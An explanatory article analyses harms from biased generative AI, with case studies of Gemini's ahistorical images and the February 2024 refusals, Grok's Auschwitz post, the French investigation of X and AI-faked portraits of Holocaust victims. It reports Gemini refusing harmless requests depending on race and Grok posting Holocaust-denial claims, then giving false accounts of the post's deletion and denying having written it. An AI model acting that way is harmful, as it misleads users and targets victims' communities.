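# Harms from biased generative AI: false history and discrimination against protected groups

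## What separates a harm from an embarrassing error

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, after learning from large collections of examples. The best-known kind is the large language model, which produces text in systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Some generative AI output misrepresents the past, as when a chatbot understates the death toll of a massacre or an image generator puts the wrong people in a historical uniform. Other output treats people differently by race, sex, religion, age, disability or dialect. Someone can lose a job or a grant because of such faults, but the faults can also do little more than briefly embarrass the developer. Telling these outcomes apart is hard, partly because most articles on algorithmic harm never define harm, according to *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark,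 2024).

### How an answer comes about, and where bias gets in

A large language model splits text into short pieces called tokens. To write, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities come from training, in which the developer runs the model on an enormous body of writing and adjusts its internal numbers to improve its predictions. Many image generators start from random noise and refine it step by step until it matches the request. Neither procedure checks the result against the facts, although many products now add a web search.

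Bias can enter at five points. The first is the training data. A model trained mostly on texts about male surgeons will tend to produce "he" for a surgeon. The second is post-training, when developers shape how the model answers and how it treats groups of people. This can reduce that tendency or overcorrect into the opposite error. The third is the developers' hidden instructions, which the software attaches to each request and users normally never see. The fourth is the user's question. For example, asking "Why do historians exaggerate the famine?" makes an answer that accepts the premise more likely. The fifth is how someone uses the answer.

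According to an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Friedman and Nissenbaum in 1996 distinguished three sources of bias in computer systems: social institutions and practices that predate the system, technical constraints, and the context of use. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) traces such problems through a machine learning system's development, from data collection to deployment. Bias from the context of use is easy to miss because the same model can work tolerably in one setting and do damage in another.

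### Harm to a group's prospects and harm to its image

A protected group is a set of people who share a characteristic, such as race, sex, religion, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. Its members suffer allocative harm when they lose a job, loan, treatment, grant or other good because they belong to the group. They can also suffer representational harm, which comes from how the group is portrayed, for example through stereotypes, erasure or denial of its past.

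Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach introduced this pair of terms to machine learning in 2017. Crawford presented it to a wider audience that year in a keynote, "The Trouble with Bias", which Gizmodo (2017) covered. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) defined the terms in wording that many later papers borrow. In their account, a system does allocational harm when it distributes resources or opportunities unfairly between social groups. It does representational harm when it shows some groups in a less favorable light, demeans them or fails to recognize that they exist.

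For *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks. They divide allocative harm into lost opportunity, such as a wrongly denied mortgage or kidney transplant, and economic loss, such as a higher price for the same product. They list six types of representational harm, including stereotyping, demeaning and erasing. They also include harm from worse service, harm to relations between people and harm to society at large.

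A single image generator can produce several of these harms. In *From Melting Pots to Misrepresentations*, Gautam, Venkit and Ghosh (2024) asked Google's Imagen 2 for "an upper class family" and got pictures of affluent people who looked white and Western. When they asked for a working-class family, Imagen 2 rejected the prompt as a policy violation. The first result is a stereotype. Gautam and colleagues class the refusal as both poor service and erasure.

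Discrimination law draws a different distinction, between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. The EEOC, the US agency that enforces federal employment discrimination law, equates it with intentional discrimination. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking rule that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. The test starts from a disproportionately large negative effect, regardless of the employer's motive. In employment law both ideas apply to decisions such as hiring and firing, so they fit allocative harm far better than a chatbot's unflattering portrayal of a religion.

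### False history and ordinary revision

A group's past is part of how others see it, and the most careful vocabulary for falsifying one comes from the study of the Holocaust. The International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance, an intergovernmental body, adopted its definitions in 2013. In IHRA's *Working definition of Holocaust denial and distortion*, denial is the claim that the genocide did not take place, and it may include casting doubt on the gas chambers or on the intention to kill. Distortion leaves the event standing and bends the account of it. IHRA lists five forms:

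- excusing or minimizing the event or the part that collaborators played in it;
- grossly understating the number of victims against reliable sources;
- blaming Jews for their own genocide;
- presenting the genocide as a good thing;
- shifting responsibility for the camps from Nazi Germany to other nations.

Sanitization is milder and harder to catch. It means leaving out or softening the worst facts about an event, so every remaining sentence may be true.

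Historical revisionism in the bad sense alters or denies well-documented facts to serve a cause. Historians also revise one another's work, but they do so by citing documents and answering critics. For example, they still argue over when in 1941 the Nazi leadership decided to exterminate the Jews. A newly found diary could change their conclusions about the date, but none of them doubts that the killing happened.

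That definition depends on motive, as does much of IHRA's wording, such as "attempts" and "intentional efforts". Such wording is hard to apply to a language model, which may understate a death toll because its training data is thin, without anyone intending to distort history. In a later explanation, included in the European Jewish Congress' *What is Holocaust distortion and why is it a problem*, IHRA accepts that distortion can be unintentional and holds that even then it feeds antisemitic narratives. Motive still matters for blaming a developer or a user, but it matters very little for deciding whether a reader was misinformed.

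### From output to harm

A biased output becomes a harm when someone sees it and believes or acts on it, and an identifiable person or group loses something as a result. If someone notices and corrects the output before people rely on it or lose anything because of it, it is a contained flaw.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different steps. A test of a model covers only the first step. An experiment on people can measure whether readers believe what they see, and a court record may establish a loss without making clear what part the software played. Researchers have often cited harms at later steps without measuring them. Of the 146 papers on bias in language technology that Blodgett and colleagues surveyed, 30 gave allocational harm as a motive and only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Many of the rest imagined a downstream effect, usually on résumé filtering, and then measured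 something else.

The step from seeing to believing is especially doubtful. Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, object that much of the literature assumes exposure to a negative association causes people to accept it. People also reason, and they can check what they read against their own experience. On the last step, *I don't see myself represented here at all* (2024), a study of how users experience an image generator's output, places allocational harm mostly at the point where someone builds the tool into another service.

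Four questions help to place a case along this path:

1. Did anyone rely on the output?
2. Who lost what?
3. Could the people affected notice the fault and contest it?
4. Did the fault repeat at scale before someone corrected it?

The first two determine whether there is a harm at all, and the other two affect how bad it is. A rejected applicant who never learns why cannot appeal, whereas a reader who sees a wrong date can check it. Scale matters because small effects add up. Chien and Danks note that a slight drop in one person's willingness to apply for a job may call for no response, while the same drop across a whole group may call for a large one.

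The questions do not supply a cut-off. According to *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025), whoever designs a measure has to justify the threshold at which a difference becomes a concern in its context. A two-point difference between groups in who gets an interview matters more than a two-point difference in the politeness of replies.

### Why the ridiculous error is often the safer one

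An absurd output tends to fail at the third step. Readers laugh when a chatbot gives Napoleon a mobile phone, but a student copies the number into an essay when the chatbot reports two-thirds of a massacre's real death toll in a calm paragraph with the right place and year. The European Jewish Congress quotes Yehuda Bauer, the historian and honorary chairman of IHRA, making the general point that "a half truth is worse than a full lie."

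People tend to share screenshots of ridiculous errors, so the errors that become famous are likely to be those that misled the fewest people. Plausible errors leave little trace, which makes the problem harder to study through the news.

An error can be too absurd to mislead anyone and still insult people. In 2015 Google Photos, which used image recognition to sort pictures and did not generate them, labeled a user's Black friends as gorillas. Presumably nobody was misled, but the label repeated one of the oldest racist slurs to the people it targets, and they were harmed before Google could fix it.

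### Does a slur have to cost anyone anything?

The question "who lost what?" seems to assume that harm means missing out on a job or loan, an assumption much of the literature rejects. Blodgett and colleagues urge researchers to treat representational harms as harmful in their own right, because language is one way societies keep some groups below others.

Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) take the argument furthest in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*. They borrow the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between what a person does in speaking, such as asking for the salt, and what happens as a result, such as someone passing it. They treat a system's output as the act and harm as a result. But they say one result, the entrenchment of a harmful social hierarchy, occurs as soon as the system generates the output. They list denying or minimizing a group's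 suffering among the outputs that have this effect, and class it as erasure. By this reasoning, a sanitized answer about a genocide would do harm as soon as it was generated.

The objection is right that a person can lose standing or self-respect, and an answer to the second question may name either loss. Chien and Danks describe an applicant whom an algorithm marks as a credit risk but still finds suitable for a loan. There is no allocative harm because the applicant gets the money, but they may come away thinking less of themselves.

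It is much less convincing about timing. Chien and Danks define representational harm as changes in what people believe and feel, and treat events such as hate crimes as signs of it. Output can cause those changes only if someone encounters it. Shelby and colleagues define harms as adverse lived experiences that result from a system's operation in the world. It is hard to see how a paragraph that nobody reads could entrench anything. Corvi and colleagues themselves accept that some effects, such as a group's withdrawal from public debate, cannot be measured from outputs alone and probably need studies of behavior over time.

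A claim of representational harm requires evidence that the output affected someone, but not that they lost wages. That evidence is hard to get because the effects are subtle and diffuse, and a survey after every chat would irritate users and skew their answers. The lack of a measured effect is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

### The OECD's definitions

Governments have a vocabulary of their own for this, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies, settled after more than 18 months of expert discussion. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, count an event as an AI incident when the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm of one of four kinds:

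- injury to people's health, including mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violation of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labor and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, and near misses fall under it.

The distinction between actual and potential harm is similar to the one between a harm and a contained flaw. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also defines incidents by their effects. But a contained flaw need not be a hazard, since some errors are too silly to have hurt anybody. The OECD's idea of harm is also wider, because it classes hate speech and misinformation as harms to rights and damage to an organization's reputation as harm to property. A scandal that hurt only the company behind the software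 could therefore qualify as an incident.

In practice, the definition is applied loosely. The OECD runs a monitor that labels news stories automatically, and notes that the labels are not its official view. The monitor's entry on the Gemini images of February 2024, *Google Gemini AI Faces Backlash Over Political and Racial Bias*, is labelled an "AI incident" and lists psychological and reputational harm. But the monitor labelled two of the articles under the same entry as involving no harm that met the criteria.

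The OECD's reporting form comes closer to covering the four questions. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. The criteria cover overreliance on the system, the number of people affected and the breadth of deployment. None covers whether those people could notice the fault or contest it, which is a real gap in reporting discrimination.

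### One sentence in two places

In a hypothetical case, a student asks a chatbot why his sister left her engineering job, and the reply includes the sentence "Women rarely stay interested in technical work." He reads it to her, and she tells him that she left for better pay. He did not rely on the claim, and the person best placed to dispute it was there to correct it, so the worst one can say is that she had to hear it. If she had been seventeen and choosing a degree, with no one to dispute the claim, the same reply might have done her a lasting representational harm.

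Now suppose the same model summarizes job applications for an employer, and the sentence appears in the file of Ruth, a network engineer. The recruiter, who has two hundred files to get through in an afternoon, relies on the sentence and rejects her by form email. She loses the chance of an interview and will probably never learn why. If the employer runs every application through the same tool, other women lose out as well. In the OECD's terms, this is an incident because it breaches laws that protect labor rights, whereas the dinner-table version is a hazard at most.

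Ruth's file could hardly prove any of this, because a recruiter can always name another reason. Someone would have to run a paired audit, submitting files that are identical except for a sign of group membership and comparing the decisions. Suppose the auditor sends the employer many copies of one résumé, half under the name Ruth and half under Robert. If 22 percent of the Ruths and 30 percent of the Roberts get an interview, the difference, called the callback gap, is 8 percentage points.

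## Google's Gemini images of February 2024

The best-known case of generative AI falsifying history lasted about three weeks. At the start of February 2024, Google gave its chatbot, Bard, the ability to generate images, including images of people. It renamed the chatbot Gemini on February 8, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024). Later that month, users of the social network X began posting pictures with obvious historical errors. *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI*, by the technology researcher Thao Phan, describes requests for America's founders, Vikings, the Pope and German soldiers of 1943 that returned almost exclusively Black, Asian, Indigenous and other nonwhite people. One user who asked for the King of England got a middle-aged white man, a drawing of Charles III, a young Black woman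 and a young Asian man.

VentureBeat reported that Gemini also refused to depict German soldiers of the 1930s or a man in Tiananmen Square in 1989, when the Chinese army crushed pro-democracy protests there. According to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, Gemini refused to show pictures or achievements of white people.

Google reacted within days. On February 21 Jack Krawczyk, a senior director of product, acknowledged "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions", and some users who were still testing Gemini noticed better results. The next day Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. On February 23 the senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) apologized in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* and explained what had happened.

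Complaints about Gemini's written answers followed, including its answer to a question about whether the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, is a fascist. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 645* collects 35 reports on the affair. In them, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, calls the output "completely unacceptable", and its co-founder Sergey Brin admits "we definitely messed up".

Quartz reported at the time that the tool would be back in a few weeks, but pictures of people took six months to return. In August 2024 Google's *New in Gemini* announced their return with a newer model, Imagen 3, starting with paying customers who used English. Google said it had improved the technology and the tests it ran before release. Engadget's *Gemini will soon generate AI images of people again* reported that at that point the tool would not make photorealistic pictures of identifiable people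 or any pictures of children.

### How the correction went wrong

Image models learn from pictures on the web, which show some groups far more often than others, especially in positions of authority. Phan cites a study in which OpenAI's DALL-E 2 produced white men 97 percent of the time for prompts such as "CEO" or "director". Google built Gemini's tool on Imagen 2, which drew affluent white people when researchers asked for an upper-class family, so its engineers had a real bias to correct. Raghavan said that someone who asks for football players probably does not want to see only one ethnicity.

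A developer can make the people in generated images more varied by tuning the model in post-training, or by having software rewrite the user's request before the image model receives it. OpenAI rewrote requests for DALL-E 2, adding words such as "African" or "Asian". Raghavan mentioned only "tuning", which could mean either method. Phan thinks the pictures are strong evidence of rewriting, but accepts that this is not certain.

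The following examples are invented, but they show how a rewriting rule can work well on one request and fail on another.

| The user types | The image model receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a doctor talking to a patient | a South Asian woman doctor talking to a patient | A reasonable picture |
| a white veterinarian with a dog | the same words, because they already specify a race | What the user asked for |
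| a German soldier in 1943 | a Black German soldier in 1943 | False history |

A rule that only checks whether the user has named a race can't distinguish the first request from the third. Nearly all German soldiers in 1943 were white, but the words "German soldier in 1943" don't include that fact. The software would need both the fact and a way to determine that it matters. Raghavan described this as a failure to account for "cases that should clearly not show a range".

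Such a rule would also fail almost every time. If it chose at random from five ethnic groups, one of them white, for each of four pictures, the chance that all four soldiers would be white is one in 625. This may be why so many users could reproduce the fault so quickly.

The refusals had a different cause. Developers train models to decline risky requests, and Raghavan wrote that Gemini had become "way more cautious than we intended" and treated harmless prompts as sensitive. That explains a general reluctance, but not why Gemini refused requests about white people and fulfilled the same requests about others. A plausible reason is that phrases celebrating white people appear on the web largely in racist writing, so a filter for racism flags them. Google has not confirmed this.

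Other developers also overcorrected. Meta's Imagine tool drew people of color as the American founders, and in some later hiring tests, language models favored the groups that employers have traditionally passed over.

### Who was harmed?

Nobody seems to have relied on the pictures to learn about Vikings or popes. People shared them because they were absurd, which sets them apart from the chatbot Grok's matter-of-fact post repeating a Holocaust deniers' claim about Auschwitz. The pictures did influence what some people believed about Google, and commentators held them up as evidence that a "woke" agenda had taken over the company.

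Google's loss was the clearest. It damaged its reputation and went six months without a feature it had just launched. Users whose requests Gemini refused lost a little service. If the refusals depended on the race of the people in the picture, they also harmed those users, but only slightly, since another tool or an ordinary image search could supply most of what they wanted. Some white viewers felt that Gemini had erased them, and Black or Asian viewers might reasonably have disliked seeing people like themselves in Nazi uniform. Either reaction could amount to representational harm, but nobody appears to have measured how common or lasting these reactions were.

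Most adults could spot the errors at once, and thousands complained about them in public. A ten-year-old who asked for a picture of a medieval king would have had more trouble spotting them. Users could also see when Gemini refused a request, but they had to try the same request with another race to discover any difference in treatment.

The fault repeated at scale. The tool was open to the public for about three weeks, and Raghavan's post does not include the number of faulty pictures. But Google withdrew the tool a day after acknowledging the problem, so the ahistorical pictures were close to a contained flaw. The refusals are more plausibly a harm, because a refused user loses something whether or not anyone believes the output.

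### Why two databases disagree

The editor's note on incident 645 in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, similarly describes the primary impact as damage to Google's reputation, as does the entry's title. This is one editor's reading of press reports and Google's statements. However, another field in the entry lists the "general public" as the harmed party. An automatic classifier filed the case under false or misleading information, not under discrimination.

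The OECD monitor's automatic entry justifies its "incident" label by describing the pictures as "potentially violating rights", and cites Google's apology as confirmation that the system caused harm. The apology shows that Google thought the output was bad, but not that anyone lost a right. One of the articles behind the entry is about claims that Google manipulated search results to influence elections, not about the pictures.

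A second automatic entry, OECD's *Google Gemini AI Accused of Ideological Bias and Misinformation in Content Moderation*, goes further, stating that Gemini's outputs "violated rights". It covers the absence of white people from Gemini's pictures and its written answers, chiefly a refusal to call communism evil. The entry rests on five articles from sites such as ZeroHedge and NaturalNews, which have a record of publishing conspiracy theories. The software restated the articles' accusations in the OECD's vocabulary. It classed one of the five as only a hazard because the article documented no actual harm.

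Neither database's entry is based on an original investigation. The editor's judgment is more credible because it at least matches the losses the reports describe. The OECD's label mostly shows that journalists and commentators described the pictures as harmful.

### Discrimination, blunder or insult

Gemini's critics accused Google of discriminating against white people and deliberately rewriting history. Fox Business described pictures "downplaying or even ignoring White people", and others compared Google to the lying government in George Orwell's *1984*. Elon Musk, the owner of X, called the programming behind the pictures "anti-civilisational".

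The critics are right that the variety was deliberate. Krawczyk wrote that Google designs its image tools "to reflect our global user base" and would continue to do so for open-ended requests. The refusals are the critics' best evidence, because a tool that celebrates every race but one treats people unequally, whatever its makers intended. The charge of rewriting history is much weaker, because historical revisionism serves a cause, and an image of a Black soldier in Hitler's army serves no obvious one. Google also disowned the pictures as soon as they drew attention.

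Phan sees the episode as a technical error that commentators turned into a culture-war story. Phan argues that developers patch biased models with "brittle" fixes because retraining them on better data is difficult and expensive, and that commentators read a failed patch as proof of a conspiracy because it matched an existing fear that white people are being replaced. Phan adds that the outcry over imaginary erasures drew attention away from the treatment of minority workers at AI companies. Phan's account fits the mechanism well and explains why a fault that misled so few people became so famous. But Phan does not discuss the refusals to depict white people, which a failed attempt at variety cannot explain.

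A third worry concerns the Nazi pictures. Scott Nover, in *AI doesn't understand race*, observes that an image model can reproduce a Nazi uniform without understanding who wore it or what they did. A racially mixed German army makes light of a regime that murdered millions of people over their supposed race. It also hides the racism at the center of Nazi rule, which could mislead someone who knows little about the period. There is no evidence that the pictures misled anyone, but this is the most serious objection to their content.

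Refusing all such requests would avoid the insult but leave parts of history undepicted. DALL-E refused Nover's request for an American soldier in World War II, citing the risk of trivializing sensitive events. It drew American soldiers in World War I and earlier wars, but none in later ones. Gemini's refusal to depict Tiananmen Square is more troubling, because the Chinese government works hard to suppress the memory of the protests there. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, used that refusal to argue for open models that users can control. Nover expected developers to sanitize their tools further and refuse more potentially controversial requests.

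### From pictures to federal contracts

The pictures' largest effect was political. On July 23, 2025, US President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which the Federal Register (2025) published as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Its leading example is an AI model that gave Vikings, popes and America's founders a different race or sex from the one they really had. It also mentions a model that would not celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other races. The order does not mention the German soldiers or name any company, but TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* identifies the models as Gemini and Meta's Imagine.

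According to the order, the model made these errors because its developer had trained it to put diversity ahead of accuracy. Google said it had overlooked the requests where variety made no sense. In both accounts, the developer tuned the model toward variety, but they differ on whether it knowingly gave up accuracy.

The order tells federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and indicate uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into the output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's definition covers only models that answer in natural language, so it does not apply to purchases of image generators like the one that made the Gemini pictures.

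Russell Vought (2025), director of the White House budget office, set out the details in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Agencies must obtain a policy on acceptable use, a summary of how the model works, guidance for users and a way to report outputs that break the principles. They may also ask for the hidden instructions that shape a model's answers, which could reveal a rewriting rule. For image generators, agencies need to follow the guidance only "where practicable". The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

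Agencies have since written this into contracts. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) includes a clause requiring contractors to test for ideological and demographic bias, using pairs of matching prompts where feasible. The department can withhold payment if a contractor fails to fix a violation. A matched pair, such as one request to celebrate white inventors and another to celebrate Black inventors, would probably have exposed Gemini's unequal refusals before launch. Matched prompts would have been much less useful for catching errors in its images of Vikings, which have to be checked against historical facts.

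In a memo of October 20, 2026, the Pentagon reminded buyers that compliance is mandatory and gave them templates to adapt, according to Harper (2026), *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the government, was less strict. Its clause took effect on October 19 and covers chatbots and other products in which a language model is a material feature, according to the law firm Wiley Rein (*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*).

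*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that the GSA had dropped most mentions of "unbiased AI principles", along with a ban on embedding partisan judgments. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" at accuracy, and the policy omits the word "historical", which came before "accuracy" in Trump's order. But the government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time.

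Will (2026) found in *'Hallelujah'* that critics of the earlier drafts were mostly relieved. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, still thought an official could "force the hand of a vendor". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. McSherry feared that officials could apply the label to whatever they disliked and refuse to work with the company that produced it.

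## False history that reached the public

On November 17, 2025, an X user asked Grok, the platform's chatbot, whether the gas chambers at Auschwitz were originally disinfection rooms. Grok replied in French that the plans of the crematoria showed "facilities designed for disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus". The SS used Zyklon B, a cyanide pesticide, to murder people in those chambers. Grok also claimed that the ventilation was unsuited to mass executions and that the cyanide residues were too small for "repeated homicidal gassings".

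More than a million people died at Auschwitz, most of them Jews. Grok's reply denied the main method used to murder them. It did so in a few calm, technical sentences, without the absurdity that made Google's Gemini images easy to ridicule.

### Two days online

Elon Musk's company xAI develops Grok and runs it inside X. PolitiFact explains that users can tag Grok beneath a post and often get a public reply of under 450 characters. According to Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *Elon Musk's Grok goes viral for reviving a long-debunked claim about Auschwitz*, this exchange took place under a post by a convicted French Holocaust denier and neo-Nazi militant. Users there were asking Grok about common Holocaust myths. Euronews reported in a video that the account that asked about disinfection spreads antisemitic claims and praises Hitler.

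The reply was still visible at 18:00 GMT on Wednesday, two days after it appeared, and had a million views, according to Justice Info's *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'*. On Tuesday, in a German reply to a different prompt, Grok called the claim "false" and described it as "immediately deleted and corrected", although the original reply stayed online for at least another day. In other replies, Grok denied having made the claim.

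Later posts from Grok's account corrected the error and cited evidence that the Nazis used Zyklon B to murder more than a million people at Auschwitz. X added no clarification, according to an Associated Press (AP) report in Newsday. When the AP asked Grok about Auschwitz that Friday, the answers appeared accurate.

### Where the claim came from

The post started from the fact that the SS used Zyklon B at Auschwitz against the lice that spread typhus. But the Auschwitz Memorial, the museum at the site, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that the rooms for disinfecting clothes were simple structures. Plans of the crematoria, by contrast, show undressing rooms, openings for introducing the Zyklon B, elevators for corpses and large ovens. The SS's complete inventory of the camp's disinfection rooms, dated July 30, 1943, does not include the gas chambers.

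The argument about residues goes back to the discredited Leuchter Report, written by Fred Leuchter, who falsely claimed to be an engineer. Leuchter illegally took samples from the ruins of the gas chambers and argued that low cyanide readings ruled out mass gassing. The manager of the lab that tested the samples later said that Leuchter's method made the results effectively meaningless. Low readings are expected because cyanide kills people faster than lice and at much lower concentrations, so the gas chambers absorbed less of it than the delousing rooms. The JC (2025) noted that the post also closely resembled remarks by the Holocaust denier David Irving.

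Grok wrote that the accepted history survives because of "laws that suppress questioning", one-sided education and a "cultural taboo". This may be the most damaging part, because it gives readers a reason to distrust any later correction.

The model was probably repeating denial literature. Few people write about cyanide in the walls of crematoria except deniers and the scholars who refute them. A question that used the deniers' vocabulary, in a thread that a denier had started, would make the model more likely to produce text like theirs. This explanation remains a guess, since X and xAI did not immediately answer the AP's request for comment.

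### Bias in Grok or intent in the user

The user very likely wanted the answer Grok gave, but a sound model would have answered "no" even to a leading question. Outsiders can't tell how much the model and the user each contributed, because they lack facts such as Grok's hidden instructions that day and how much of the thread the software passed to the model.

Someone with access to that version of Grok could test these explanations by asking the same question hundreds of times, in neutral and loaded wording, with and without the denier's thread. If the denial appeared only in the thread, the main fault would be that Grok goes along with whoever is asking. If neutral questions produced it too, the model would be biased toward denial, and a pupil asking innocently could get the same answer.

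It is hard to attribute all of Grok's behavior to one user. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien describe two earlier episodes in the same year, each given a different explanation.

| 2025 | What Grok posted | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|
| May | The Nazis murdered six million Jews, but Grok was "sceptical of these figures" | A later Grok post: a "programming error" and an "unauthorised change" |
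| July | Praise for Adolf Hitler, with Grok calling itself MechaHitler | Musk: Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" |
| November | The crematoria at Auschwitz were for disinfection | A later Grok post: a glitch from "unfiltered training data" |

Each of the three explanations involves a different source of bias: the developer's changes, the user's question or the training data. The November explanation is very weak evidence of the cause, because Grok generated it in the same way as any other text and the same post was wrong about the deletion.

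Another possible cause, according to PolitiFact, is that programmers under Musk's direction were trying to remove "woke ideology" from Grok's replies. If so, Grok's failure would be an overcorrection like Gemini's, in the opposite political direction. The complainants in France, the rights groups LDH and SOS Racisme, blamed X as a whole. They argue in *Contestation de crime contre l'humanité et négationnisme sur le réseau social X* (2025) that the post was predictable because X's algorithms favor hateful content and the platform lacks moderation. That is plausible, since Grok can draw on posts from X, but their statement offers no evidence for it.

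### The Paris investigation

Disputing that Nazi crimes happened or were genocidal can be a crime in France. Several ministers reported Grok's posts to the Paris prosecutor as "manifestly illicit", and LDH and SOS Racisme filed a criminal complaint. The European Commission called some of Grok's output "appalling".

The Paris prosecutor was already investigating X before Grok's post. According to *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026), the case began in January 2025 with two complaints about X's recommendation algorithm. One came from Eric Bothorel, a member of parliament, who feared that changes to the algorithm were reducing the diversity of voices on X. Within two days of Grok's post, prosecutors had added the post to the case and promised to analyze how the AI worked.

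On February 3, 2026, investigators searched X's Paris offices. *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation* (Corbet, 2026) reported that by then the case also covered sexual deepfakes and images of child abuse. The Paris prosecutor's office (2026) summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's chief executive until July 2025, to voluntary interviews on April 20. It called its approach "constructive" at that stage and said the aim was to make X comply with French law. Neither came, according to an AP report in Newsday.

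On May 6 the prosecutor opened a judicial investigation, which puts investigating judges in charge, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). The Paris prosecutor's office (2026) listed nine suspected offenses. Eight concern matters such as child abuse images, deepfakes and the handling of data. The ninth is denial of a crime against humanity, "facilitated" by Grok. That wording describes Grok as an instrument, so the judges must still decide which person or company, if any, is responsible for what it produced.

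The office asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, a step that comes before any trial and is not a finding of guilt. The judges can do this by summoning them or, if they don't appear, by issuing a warrant with the same effect. According to *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026), Johanna Brousse, who heads the office's cybercrime section, was still calling for Musk's formal investigation in late August, in a book due out on September 2. This suggests that the judges had not taken the step when the book went to press.

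X rejects the whole case. In July 2025 it accused prosecutors of "distorting French law" to serve a political agenda and restrict free speech. After the search, it called the raid "staged" and the allegations "baseless", and said it "categorically denies any wrongdoing". Musk called the search a "political attack". Turki (2026), in *Elon Musk skips probe as France investigates X*, also quotes the company's words "politicized" and "abusive". In the replies that Hendrix and Turki quote, neither X nor Musk addresses what Grok wrote about Auschwitz.

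A conviction on the ninth count would establish that someone broke French law, but not that any reader came to doubt the gas chambers. The people with the clearest grievance are survivors, the families of the dead, and other Jews whom denial targets. Their harm is easy to infer from what the post contained and how many times X displayed it, and the Memorial and the rights groups protested at once. The flaw was not contained, because the post had many views before anyone took it down. But nobody seems to have surveyed the people concerned, so the post is a strong case of representational harm whose size is unknown.

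### Invented portraits of real victims

The Auschwitz Memorial had also spent much of 2025 dealing with fake pictures of victims. It publishes victims' names, photographs and short biographies on social media. In May it warned that Facebook pages, including one called "90's History", were publishing similar biographies with pictures "clearly made by artificial intelligence", according to NDTV's *Auschwitz museum warns against fake AI images of victims*.

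Many of the words in these posts were accurate. PetaPixel's *Auschwitz Museum Asks Facebook Page to Stop Making AI Pictures* (2025) quotes a statement in which the Memorial complained that the posts copied its names, dates and biographical facts and paired them with "digital inventions, often stylized or sanitized". The Nazis deported one victim, a French Jewish boy named Léon Gorfinkel, to Auschwitz on September 2, 1942, and killed him. The page invented a birthday scene for him, with a cake. Jewish News' *Disgust at fake AI Holocaust victim images on social media* found that the page had replaced the real, grainy photograph of another victim, a Dutch Jewish woman named Helena Waterman-de Jong, with a polished portrait.

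Other pages invented the story as well as the picture. In July 2025, posts with a picture of a violinist in a concentration camp were shared thousands of times, in several languages and on several platforms. The caption named him as Henek and described him playing Schubert in tears while prisoners walked to the gas chambers. Musicians did play in the camps, but the picture shows no real person and the story is made up, according to Keating and Gkogkou in *AI images of Holocaust violin players circulate online*. EBU Spotlight's *Auschwitz Memorial steps in over viral AI photo of violinist* pointed out that the violin has only three strings.

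The motive appears to have been money. Facebook pays some page owners according to the attention their posts attract, and posts about a murdered child attract a lot. AAP's *Australian Holocaust survivors turned into AI clickbait* traced most of the accounts it examined to Pakistan, using Facebook's information about its pages. Those accounts had also made up childhood pictures of Eddie Jaku, a Holocaust survivor in Australia, and left many of their fakes unlabeled. Another page still had the name of The Two Pennies, a pub in northeastern England. Hackers had taken over the pub's account, and someone in Sri Lanka was running it, with 23,000 followers, according to an Agence France-Presse report in Malay Mail (2025).

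Bias in the model explains very little of this, because the image generators presumably produced what the page owners asked for. The owners fabricated the pictures for advertising income, and another sad subject would have been just as profitable. They were not promoting denial, so the pictures are not historical revisionism.

The evidence of harm is better here than for Grok's post because some of the people affected described it. Shaina Brander, a 31-year-old New Yorker, told the agency that the images seemed almost mocking, "like we could just artificially recreate that loss". She is only one person, but she belongs to the group with the most reason to object. The most tangible harm was to the pub, which lost years of posts and its followers.

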